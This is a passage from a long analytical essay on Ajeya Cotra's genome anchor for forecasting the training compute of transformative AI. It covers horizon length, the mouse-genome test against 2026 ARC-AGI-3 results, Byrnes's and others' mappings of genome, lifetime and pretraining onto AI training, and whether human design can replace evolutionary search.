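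The parameter count is approximate. Cotra was fairly sure of the 750 megabytes, but counting one parameter per byte is a convention, and counting one per bit would multiply P by eight. Cotra also noted that a more careful count would include only the part of the genome that shapes the relevant features of the brain. If that part were a tenth of the genome, the estimate would fall by a factor of 6 to 10, depending on α. The report's distribution allows P to be off by about three orders of magnitude in either direction, which easily covers both corrections.

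### Between a lifetime and evolution

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between the lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP and the evolution total of 10^41 FLOP is 10^32.5, or about 3 × 10^32. The genome median is only one order of magnitude higher.

The estimate didn't have to fall between the two totals, because neither is an input to the formula. With a horizon of one day instead of five years, the median would fall to about 10^30 FLOP. If the horizon stayed at five years but the model had 3 × 10^14 parameters, the number Cotra expected for an ordinary network that runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, and needed one data point per parameter, the result would be 5 × 10^38 FLOP. The estimate is near the middle because it combines a long horizon with a small number of parameters.

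A single data point takes 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the lifetime total, because the model uses ten times as much computation per second as a brain but runs for only five years. By the search-cost identity, the genome estimate is therefore the computation needed for roughly two billion trials, each taking about one human lifetime of computation, while evolution's total is equivalent to 10^17 lifetimes.

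The genome anchor resembles evolution in the length of its trials. Natural selection could act on a genome's effect on learning only after an animal had lived long enough to benefit from it, and the anchor assumes that a developer must wait just as long, in subjective time, for each useful signal. The anchor assumes fewer trials than evolution needed, which Epoch AI attributes to gradient descent being more efficient than natural selection. According to Epoch AI, the anchor has no short-horizon or medium-horizon versions because feedback about a genome's fitness is sparse, so the analogy makes sense only with long horizons.

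The genome anchor requires less computation than the long-horizon neural network only because its parameter count, P, is smaller. Both hypotheses assume the same computation per subjective second and the same kind of task, but the neural network has 400,000 times as many parameters. Its median is 10^38 FLOP, about 30,000 times the genome median. The genome anchor's longer typical horizon, five years compared with one year for the network, narrows the gap.

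### A new architecture or a limit on long-horizon data

Cotra saw two ways to interpret the hypothesis. Taken literally, it predicts that within two to five years researchers could design a genome-like architecture with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Each parameter would take part in about 13 million operations a second. The networks of 2020 typically used 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input. Cotra expected a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, which gives at most 1,000 operations per parameter per second.

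Some programs use far more computation per parameter. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, searched a huge number of positions but had only a modest set of adjustable numbers, such as the value of a safe king compared with control of the centre. Its programmers could write the rest by hand because they understood chess. An ordinary neural network requires much less understanding, since it has enough parameters to learn most of its structure from data. Cutting the parameters by a factor of more than a million would require programmers to write more of the structure by hand, and nobody understands how a genome builds a brain well enough to do that.

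Cotra also drew on what researchers were already doing. Networks with fewer parameters need less training data, so they cost less to train. If networks with so few parameters relative to their computation had worked well on language, games or images, researchers would probably have been using them. To make the literal interpretation true, researchers would have to learn how the genome directs brain development and imitate it, or find an equally good scheme without that knowledge.

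Even then, they might not be able to search the new space. Gradient descent works well on ordinary networks, but there was very little evidence of how well it would work on a compact code that unfolds into a huge model. The path to a good solution might be less direct, training might have to continue much longer, or gradients might not be usable at all. Each of these problems would raise the number of data points per parameter, and unusable gradients would also remove the advantage that separates this estimate from the one based on evolution.

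Cotra found the other interpretation more convincing, in which the developer trains an ordinary network with about 3 × 10^14 parameters and uses the genome only to estimate how much of the training data needs a long horizon. The network gets feedback within seconds on most of what it learns, such as grammar or quick reflexes. Only abilities that evolution had to select over generations, such as learning new skills efficiently, need trials that last for years. The genome's small size is a hint that there may be relatively little of this kind to learn.

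A rough calculation shows how much the few long trials matter. The scaling law gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points for a network of this size. Suppose that 1.8 × 10^9 of them are five-year trials, as the genome median implies, and that the rest last one second each. Then:

- The long trials take 1.8 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^24 ≈ 3 × 10^33 FLOP.
- The short ones take 6.5 × 10^14 × 10^16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

Fewer than three data points in a million are long, yet they use 99.8% of the computation. The average horizon is about eight minutes.

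The share of long trials is a guess, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If the network needed long trials for 1% of its data, the average horizon would be about 20 days. Some people Cotra spoke to thought the network would learn nearly everything by predicting what comes next and would need very little long-horizon training. Cotra also tried a model in which each timescale is ten times the previous one, from one second to 32 years, and a fixed fraction of the remaining data goes to each in turn. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80% and 4.4 years, roughly 150,000 times longer, if it is 20%. Cotra gave the genome anchor its 10% weight mostly because it was one plausible way to settle this question, and did not consider it clearly better than the others.

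### Shortening the horizon

Developers may also be able to avoid most of the long trials. A child learns to brush its teeth because a parent approves that evening, decades before the benefit is clear. Developers can likewise reward a model's immediate actions when they know which ones tend to work out, or train it to imitate experts. They can also train short steps of reasoning and chain them into a long decision. OpenAI's Dota program trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although Cotra estimated that a typical game lasted about 20. Its strategy over a whole game was mediocre, but it beat people because it was so good at fast combat. Cotra thought methods like these were more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

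Later research has cast doubt on H as a predictor of training compute. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI, because it is hard to measure accurately and the formula leaves out ways developers can save compute, such as starting with easy tasks and moving to harder ones. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes experiments with Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Training became more stable when the agent could bundle several steps into one action or work towards subgoals, and agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer and harder ones without further training. These tasks are far shorter than five years, but if the same thing happens at longer timescales, the genome formula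 overstates the compute needed for a long horizon.

### The mouse-genome test

Cotra proposed a way to check the genome anchor against results that already existed. Mice have almost exactly as many base pairs as people, so a mouse genome also counts as 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. The video-game example had put the cost of an ordinary network that learns an unfamiliar game in an hour at about $200 million. Its model used 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which is between a bee's brain and a mouse's. If the number of parameters in the genome sets the amount of long-horizon data, with one data point per parameter, the same ability takes only

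10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

At the report's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this costs $2.7 million, though the report gives $2.25 million. Several companies could easily have afforded that in 2020, and researchers had tried meta-learning in various ways, but no model could learn a complex new skill such as a game within several subjective minutes. Cotra regarded this as substantial evidence against both interpretations of the hypothesis.

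Comparing the two prices makes the evidence look stronger than it was, because the prices rest on different assumptions about data. The $200 million figure uses the scaling law, which requires about 22 data points per parameter for that network, while the $2.7 million figure assumes one data point per parameter. Under the scaling law, the genome version needs 2.1 × 10^10 data points and costs about $77 million. Cotra thought it unsurprising that nobody had spent $200 million on a model that learns games, because the ability isn't worth much by itself, and the same explanation works at $77 million.

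The test is also weak evidence about the literal interpretation. A model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters that performs 10^11 FLOP per subjective second uses about 130 operations per parameter per second, which is normal for a neural network. Researchers could have trained such a model without any genome-like architecture, so the model's absence in 2020 has no bearing on whether they could build one that uses 100,000 times as many operations per parameter.

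### Unfamiliar games in 2025 and 2026

ARC-AGI-3 directly tests whether models can learn new games. It comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. ARC Prize (2026) describes hundreds of turn-based games, each made by human designers, in which players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. They have to explore, work out what counts as winning, and apply what they have learned to harder levels. Chollet (2026) writes that the games avoid language and outside knowledge, so a model can't succeed by remembering facts from its training text.

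AI agents did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* in the summer of 2025, the winning agent scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels across three hidden games. When the full test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the most advanced AI models scored 0.26%. Repeating Cotra's check at that point would have led to the same conclusion as in 2020.

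Much of the failure turned out to be due to memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores had puzzled the company. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other condensed long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings. In August, NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by running it in AVO, an agent system that manages the model's context, tools and memory. Neither gain required training a new model.

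Newer models did better even in a minimal setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December results. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other setup uses the developer's own memory features.

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
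| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not given |

Cotra asked whether a model could learn as quickly as a person, and ARC-AGI-3 measures this by counting actions. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the baseline. With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Actions are a reasonable measure of experience, though they don't include the thinking between moves.

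People attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes each, while Cotra's calculation assumed an hour-long game. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But in 2020 Cotra found that models lacked the ability to learn a game over several subjective minutes. Models now have that ability, so the mouse-genome test no longer counts against the hypothesis.

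The success of the 2026 models doesn't count in favour of the genome anchor, because the anchor is an estimate of how much training compute is needed. The genome calculation predicted that 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough, and the ordinary-network calculation predicted about 2 × 10^25. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025. If the 2026 models took at least as much, they exceeded both predictions, so their success doesn't show which was closer. A model that learned new games after only 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training would be much better evidence for the genome anchor.

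The entries in ARC Prize's competitions come closer to that. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. The team had already won an ARC Prize milestone award in June with a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. A fair comparison would have to include the compute used to train the language model, which could be much larger than the compute the team used itself.

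There is better evidence that a small parameter count is not a barrier in itself. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, a tenth of the genome's count, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch. *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)* reports a best competition score of 24% on the test's private puzzles a year earlier. The two sets of puzzles differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. ARC-AGI-2 also has no games to explore, and the small model's result doesn't support the assumption that training needs generation-long trials.

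That assumption is now the harder one to defend. The genome calculation calls for two billion five-year trials, and a training run the size of Grok 4's has enough computation for only about 300. If 2026's models are within a few orders of magnitude of that size, they learned to pick up new games with almost no experience of the kind the genome anchor requires. Ten-minute games can't show whether the ability to learn a profession over several years will require as little of that experience. If it does, H could be far shorter than a generation, and 3 × 10^33 FLOP would be too high an estimate even for an ordinary network.

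## Which part of an AI system corresponds to the genome

In the genome anchor, the genome corresponds to a model's trained parameters. A forecaster who matches the genome to another part of an AI system gets a different total, because that choice also determines what counts as one lifetime.

Biology has two loops of learning, evolution and learning within a lifetime, while modern language models involve three. The fastest is in-context learning, which happens within a single conversation or game. The model picks up new facts and rules from its context window, the text it can take in at once, while its parameters stay fixed. Training, which changes the parameters, is slower, and the researchers' search over code and hyperparameters is slower still. The two biological loops can be matched to these three in more than one way.

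| | Genome as trained parameters | Genome as code | Pretraining in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of the genome | The trained parameters | Code and hyperparameters | No exact counterpart |
| Counterpart of an adult's synapses | The changing state of the running model | The trained parameters | Partly the parameters, partly the context window |
| One inner run | One trial of about five subjective years, 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | One whole training run, about 10^24 FLOP | One filled context window |
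| Outer loop | Gradient descent over many trials | People or programs trying out settings | Pretraining |
| Total | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | Somewhere between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP |

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, on broad data such as text from the internet. The last column gives no usable forecast, because the biological comparison shows only that pretraining should take more than a lifetime and less than evolution. The column does imply a much shorter inner run. A context window of a million tokens (the pieces of words that language models read) holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 60 hours to read.

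### Byrnes's objection to the genome anchor

Steven Byrnes, who defends the lifetime total, thinks the genome anchor compares the wrong things. People learn a great deal during their lives, so an adult brain contains far more information than the genome supplied. If people learned nothing, everything an adult brain can do would have to come from the genome, and a developer would have to search for a model that could express all of it.

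Byrnes considered one way to defend the anchor. Some networks carry a changing internal state from one moment to the next, so their parameters could correspond to the genome and their state to the synapses. The state would then have to hold many orders of magnitude more information than the parameters, but in the networks Byrnes knew of, the parameters usually held more.

Later language models come closer to fitting the anchor. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that Meta's Llama 3 adds about 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token it reads. The 70-billion-parameter version takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so its working memory would outgrow its parameters after about 440,000 tokens. That one-to-one ratio is still far below the brain's ratio of more than 130,000 synapses per byte of genome. Most of that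 memory is also just an expanded record of the text, which would fit in a few megabytes.

Byrnes then compared where brains and neural networks get their information. A brain starts with a small number of settings and adjusts a large number of synapses during one very long run of a billion subjective seconds. It gains nearly all its knowledge within that run. Training a typical neural network adjusts a large number of parameters over a huge number of very short runs, each of which adds little information to the model. Developers sometimes repeat the whole process with different values for the few hyperparameters.

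A lifetime corresponds most naturally to a complete training run, the genome to the hyperparameters, and the adult's synapses to the trained parameters. Under the genome anchor, by contrast, a lifetime corresponds to a single trial within training, such as one play of a video game. Byrnes thought this comparison confused a short trial with a long process of learning, and confused gradient descent with people adjusting settings they understand.

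In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes gives the same mapping as a table, using a program that plays Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the code repository for training and running the program, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training it, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained program. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution, so evolution doesn't appear in the table.

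To get a total from this mapping, a forecaster needs the number of complete runs. Byrnes guessed 10 to 100 and said the guess was "not based on anything in particular". With the lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP for each run, the result is

10 to 100 runs × 10^24 FLOP = 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP

Byrnes suggested that a better number could come from how often developers need to repeat a run to tune its hyperparameters. They rarely repeat a very expensive run. Byrnes believed that OpenAI trained its largest GPT-3 model only once, after working out good settings on smaller models. In the earlier notation, Byrnes's guess makes N × f about 10 to 100, and the GPT-3 example suggests it could be lower.

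One reader suggested finding out when researchers can tune settings through shortcuts like this and when they would have to search by brute force. Another estimated from Cotra's charts that Byrnes's mapping would give about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035 if the rest of the forecast stayed the same. The original median was 2052.

The 10 to 100 runs cover only tuning an algorithm, not finding it, as in Byrnes's defence of the lifetime total. By this count, computation is no longer the obstacle, since xAI used five times the upper figure on Grok 4 alone.

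The mapping is weakest after training, because an adult's synapses keep changing while the trained Pac-Man program stays the same. Byrnes calls this continued change online learning and thinks advanced AI will probably need it. Someone who works on a hard problem for ten minutes spends the last five using what they learned in the first five, and Byrnes argued that GPT-3 did not work this way. The models that learned unfamiliar games in 2026 did something similar without changing their parameters, though only over minutes.

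### How much a genome can specify

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated that the human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. Listing all 10^14 connections takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's 6 × 10^9 bits.

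A small animal's genome is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table with one bit for every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds 2 × 10^8 bits, over 2,000 times as many. A mammal's genome is too small for such a table, so its instructions have to be general rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which developing cells apply repeatedly.

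This supports Byrnes's view of the genome as a program for building and training a brain. But Zador argues that the genome holds much more than a few settings for a general learner. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Some species of deer mice dig longer and more complicated burrows than others, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Evolution favours inborn skills because an animal that can function well from birth is more likely to survive long enough to breed.

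Some of the inborn material may be instructions about what to learn. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that evolution built many specific cost functions, which are measures of error or success that train different parts of the cortex. It draws on Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and one that steers it. If the genome corresponds to code, these cost functions would be part of the code too. The genome's 750 megabytes could hold about 19 million lines of code at 40 bytes a line, which is plenty of room for them, although much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

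Another objection is that a genome means little without the cell that reads it. A reader who discussed the anchor with Byrnes pointed out that dinosaur DNA would probably be useless even with an ostrich as a surrogate mother, because the machinery in the egg and womb supplies the other half of the code. The same reader also gave a counterargument, that one type of womb can produce all the variation within a species, which suggests that the genome contains nearly all the information. But the womb could still supply a lot of information that is the same for everyone.

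A better reason to discount the objection is that a womb has no obvious way to specify which brain regions should connect. Very premature babies can also turn out neurologically normal, though this only rules out an essential contribution in the last 10 to 15 weeks of pregnancy. Even if the cell doubled the information, the genome estimate would at most double, which is far less than the three orders of magnitude Cotra already allowed for the parameter count.

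In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested how well a small "genome" can specify a large network. The large network did the task, and a small network stood in for the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, and the small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them.

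For recognising handwritten digits, each round of the experiment went as follows:

1. The large network trained briefly on 10,000 images.
2. The small network learned to reproduce the large network's connection strengths as closely as it could.
3. The small network generated a complete new set of connections, and the large network started the next round from those.

After 500 rounds, the researchers tested a newly generated network before it had any training of its own. They did the same with a set of small colour photographs. An untrained network with random connections gets about 10% right on either task.

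| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, networks started at nearly full performance even with about 3,500-fold compression. The human genome would have to compress the brain's wiring about 170 times as much. Compression on that scale is more plausible than it seems, because the smallest genome the method allows grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

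The generated networks started out better but did not learn faster. On the photographs, their accuracy followed the same curve as an ordinary network's, as if they had joined it partway through training. Networks whose genome came from the digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than random ones. Some other tests did show faster learning. When only the first two layers came from the genome trained on photographs, a network learned to read house numbers faster than one that copied those layers directly. A simulated cheetah with a compressed network also adapted to 50% stronger gravity much faster than one with an uncompressed network.

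These results show that a compact code can carry skills as well as a method of learning. They give less support to the genome anchor, which assumes that a search over few parameters needs little data. The small network had only 2,000 parameters, but the 500 rounds on digits add up to about 83 passes through the training images, compared with about 20 for the ordinary network. The comparison is rough because Shuvaev and colleagues weren't trying to save data. But their method trains the full network in every round, so it wouldn't produce the data saving that the anchor assumes.

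The experiment also differs from biology by copying what the large network learns in one round directly into the genome for the next, which makes the search much easier. An animal's genome gets no copy of what the animal learned.

### Where pretraining belongs

Pretraining also has no such barrier, because what a model learns stays in its parameters. Researchers disagree about whether this makes pretraining more like evolution or childhood learning.

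Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told Patel that he thinks of pretraining as "crappy evolution". A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has already produced that ability. AI developers don't know how to rerun evolution, but they can train a model to imitate documents from the internet, which also gives it a good starting point for later learning.

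Patel objected that evolution had to pass everything through a small amount of DNA, while a model's parameters are more like a finished brain. Evolution therefore seems to supply an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks that during pretraining a model both memorises facts and develops internal circuits for solving problems and learning in context. He would like to remove much of the memorised knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls the cognitive core.

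If Karpathy is right that pretraining does two jobs, a single run does some of what evolution did and some of what a child does by learning. Nobody has measured how much of the computation goes to each, so a forecaster can't get a clean estimate of one by subtracting the other from the total.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubted in November 2025 that pretraining has any human counterpart. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that it resembles both evolution and the first 15 years of life and is meant to fill both roles. But he said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is pretrained on, and knows much less than the model but understands it more deeply.

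Sutskever also asked how much of that advantage comes from evolution. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may inherit a great deal that helps with both. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that. If people learn them quickly and reliably, he argued, they probably have a better general way of learning and not just a large stock of inherited knowledge. This favours Byrnes's mapping. A better learning algorithm could be short enough to write as code, and a developer who had it would not need to pay for a huge pretraining run to make up for missing instincts.

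Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, placed pretraining midway between evolution and human learning. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that models read trillions of tokens, far more than any person, because they start from random parameters, while a newborn's brain regions are already connected to their inputs and outputs. He put reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, in the same position, and he put learning in context between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

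Patel asked why companies still build so many practice environments for particular software if models can learn efficiently in context. Amodei answered that the purpose is to make models better at tasks in general. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text did poorly on other kinds, and broad training on internet text fixed that. He expects the same from broad reinforcement learning. The answer is reasonable, but it means the outer loop is still running. Developers are still spending resources to improve the learner, and a count that stops at pretraining leaves those resources out.

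Some researchers would rather build the separate timescales of evolution and development into the AI system. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes combining learning from observation and learning from action, using internal signals to switch between them. The proposal takes inspiration from how organisms adapt over both timescales.

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI training should be compared to learning within a lifetime. The essay disputes a prediction that AI abilities will suddenly jump, as human abilities did with the rise of culture. Pope attributes the human jump to people teaching their children, which preserved some of what each generation learned. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Without culture,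 that learning disappears when the animal dies, and evolution makes only one small change to the genome. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of the learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

AI developers put most of a budget into one large run and use small models to choose its settings. They have no reason to train millions of learners from scratch, delete them and make one adjustment. Pope cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes predicting some of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Researchers have also tried training with an explicit inner and outer loop. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop, and a later study got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

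Pope's argument about the structure of training is convincing and gives a good reason not to start from evolution's 10^41 FLOP. He also doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final run, but that is a guess about one company's experiments in one period. By late 2025, Patel was citing public estimates that companies like OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

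Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning looks more like evolution than the training Pope had in mind does. In the simplest form, as Sutskever described it to Patel, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a problem before it gets a single grade. But training then uses that grade to adjust the model's behaviour at every step, and the model starts its next problem with everything it has learned so far. Evolution can't use what happens during an animal's life in this way.

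### Counting a cost twice or leaving it out

Each mapping assigns compute differently, so a forecaster who combines numbers from two mappings can easily go wrong. The error usually comes from multiplying them. Adding two totals does little harm, because the larger is so much bigger than the smaller. For example, the lifetime total plus the genome estimate is still 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

Byrnes's 10 to 100 runs, for example, should be multiplied by the raw lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's lifetime anchor has a median of 10^28 FLOP after corrections, and multiplying that by 10 to 100 gives 10^29 to 10^30. But the corrections already include an allowance for the trial and error needed to replace a baby's innate knowledge, so this counts some of that search twice.

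The amount of training data can lead to the same mistake. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person reading three or four words a second without a break for 32 years would read about 3.5 billion, so the training data equals roughly 3,000 such lifetimes of reading. The gap could exist because the model's learning algorithm is poor, or because the model had to learn from text what evolution builds into a child. A forecaster who multiplies the lifetime total by 3,000 for poor learning, and then again for the missing instincts, counts the same extra text twice.

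A forecast can also leave out computation. Suppose a forecaster accepts that pretraining does evolution's work, concludes that no separate search is needed, and then treats the training run as a childhood, estimating it at 10^24 FLOP. Each step makes sense within its own mapping, but together they include no computation for evolution's work. Either pretraining does that work, and the run must use more computation than a lifetime, or someone has to find the learning algorithm another way.

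Cotra's median for the genome anchor, like her other medians, leaves out the experiments researchers use to choose the code. Ten extra full-sized runs would raise it from 3 × 10^33 FLOP to more than 3 × 10^34.

A forecaster can avoid these errors by estimating the compute used by the AI system's own loops. The training run, including any reinforcement learning, gets one estimate, and experiments with code and hyperparameters get another. Learning in context during training needs no separate estimate because the training run's FLOP already include it. Biology can help with either estimate, as long as the same biological learning isn't counted in both.

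## Whether human research can replace evolutionary search

A forecaster who estimates the compute for training runs and experiments separately still has to decide how much the experiments will need. One view is that they will need little, because engineers design the learner themselves and don't have to repeat evolution's search. A developer would then need compute only for training runs and a modest number of trials, and the 10^24 FLOP of a single human lifetime would be a much better guide to the total than evolution's 10^41.

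Steven Byrnes argues for this view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The essay argues against a scenario for advanced AI in which an automated search does nearly all the work of designing a program. The program then needs no further help from the search, and the programmers don't know how it learns. Byrnes expects real development to differ from this scenario in at least one respect, but he thinks developers may well use automated search to adjust a handful of settings in an algorithm that people wrote.

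### Arguments for human design

Engineers have often copied what evolution produced without running an evolutionary search. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not simulate thousands of generations of animals and select the best fliers. Engineers built walking robots by attaching motors to hinges. Chemists working on artificial photosynthesis use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to use in a particular place. In each case people tried to understand the principle, built something, tested it and revised it.

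Flight was a favourable case, though, because an engineer can find out within seconds whether a scale model of a wing produces lift. In the notation used earlier, f was tiny. The benefit of a better way of learning may only appear after a long run on a large AI model. The precedent therefore shows that people can skip evolution's search for some things, but not that intelligence is one of them.

The history of machine learning is a closer precedent. People invented every well-known learning algorithm. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft through a mixture of imitation and several kinds of reinforcement learning. People wrote the whole learning algorithm, except perhaps the values of some settings. But none of these algorithms learns as efficiently as a person, so we can't tell from this history who or what will write one that does.

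Byrnes also proposes, as a general rule, that automated design makes sense when a program takes little computation to run and is too complicated for a person to write. A program that labels photographs meets both conditions. It can run thousands of times a second, so a search can test a huge number of versions, and it has to encode so much detail about the shapes and colours of trucks that nobody could write it by hand. Learning algorithms meet neither condition. One may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and it works by simple principles, such as changing each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. In terms of the search-cost identity, the computation per trial is so large that the number of trials has to stay small.

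Byrnes argues that evolution could have taken so long to produce a technological species even if the principles are simple, because a good learning algorithm doesn't guarantee a capable animal. The animal also needs a large enough brain, the right rewards and a culture to learn from. For early humans, sharing ideas and listening to them were each of little use without the other. AI developers can start with the knowledge people have already written down. If Byrnes is right, much of evolution's time went on problems other than finding the algorithm.

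Human design might also reduce the compute needed to run the finished program, for much the same reason as in Byrnes's calculator example. A search over large neural networks has to build every algorithm mostly out of matrix multiplications, so a network may sort a list orders of magnitude more slowly than ordinary code would on the same chip. This argument is somewhat weaker than when Byrnes made it, because language models can now write and run ordinary code when a task needs it.

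### An outer loop that restarts a long run

Evolution tests a change to the brain by growing a new animal that has to learn everything from scratch. Byrnes imagines a developer doing the same with an outer loop, which runs a learning algorithm from no knowledge until it understands the world about as well as an adult, then edits the algorithm and starts over. People need years to learn that much, and early versions of the algorithm would barely work. Byrnes therefore expects each run to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year.

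No team would wait through decades of automatic edits at that speed. The programmers would do ordinary research instead, studying each result, forming theories about what went wrong and testing them on small runs. Byrnes adds that the automatic loop would get only dozens of bits of information from its runs, enough to tune some settings in an algorithm people had designed but not enough to invent a new one.

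A more generous version of the loop makes the shortage easier to see. Suppose that in each round the developer trains 16 versions of the algorithm side by side and keeps the best. Choosing one option from 16 gives log2(16) = 4 bits, so 100 rounds give

100 × 4 = 400 bits

Choosing the best of 16 versions gives 4 bits of information, so 100 rounds give 400 bits, enough to set 40 hyperparameters, each to one of about 1,000 values. Those rounds take 1,600 full runs and, at a month per round, more than eight years. The human genome has about 6 × 10^9 bits, 15 million times as many. Adding more versions to each round helps very little, because 256 versions give 8 bits, twice the information for 16 times the computation.

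A developer could shorten each round of the search in calendar time by running the model faster, but each run would use as much computation as before. Cotra suggests that a model might go through a few subjective years in a few hours of real time. Five years in three hours is a speed-up of about 15,000 times. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, a single copy would need 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 2.5 times the average rate of Grok 4's training (about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s) if that training lasted 100 days.

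A developer could also avoid training each version of the algorithm from scratch by carrying a model's knowledge over from one version to the next. Byrnes thinks this is plausible, but somebody first has to design a separate component that stores the knowledge in a form every version can use. That design determines much of how the AI works, so the automatic search can only adjust the remaining settings.

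### How many of the genome's bits a designer needs

A designer may need far fewer than 6 × 10^9 bits. Genome size is a poor guide to ability. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the Japanese canopy plant has about fifty times as much DNA as a person. Much of the human genome also concerns things other than intelligence, such as the kidneys.

Natural selection probably could not have chosen every bit of the genome either. Cotra writes of hundreds of millions of generations of selection for the ability to learn. If selection picked one of two variants in each generation, it would contribute one bit per generation, or a few times 10^8 bits in total, which is around a twentieth of the genome. This figure is rough. Sexual reproduction can speed up selection by combining useful mutations from different parents, but some of the selected bits were for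 legs and immune systems rather than learning.

An AI also doesn't need to regulate a heartbeat or flinch at spiders. Byrnes expects developers to reproduce something like the learning algorithm of the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, and to write their own rewards. They would still have to specify how its regions (perhaps about 180) connect and what settings each uses. In a discussion with a reader, Byrnes guessed that this would take hundreds or a few thousand bits, not millions.

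The next table shows how long the 16-way search would take under different assumptions, with one month per round.

| What the search has to find | Bits | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring and settings of the cortex, near Byrnes's guess | 1,000 | 250 | 21 years |
| One hundredth of the genome | 6 × 10^7 | 1.5 × 10^7 | 1.25 million years |
| The whole genome | 6 × 10^9 | 1.5 × 10^9 | 125 million years |

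Byrnes's guess could be much too low. If evolution built many specialised cost functions into the brain, as Asterisk proposes, a designer who wants a human-like learner must specify far more than a wiring diagram. It is unknown whether an AI needs those cost functions. A developer might get the same abilities from a different reward or from more data.

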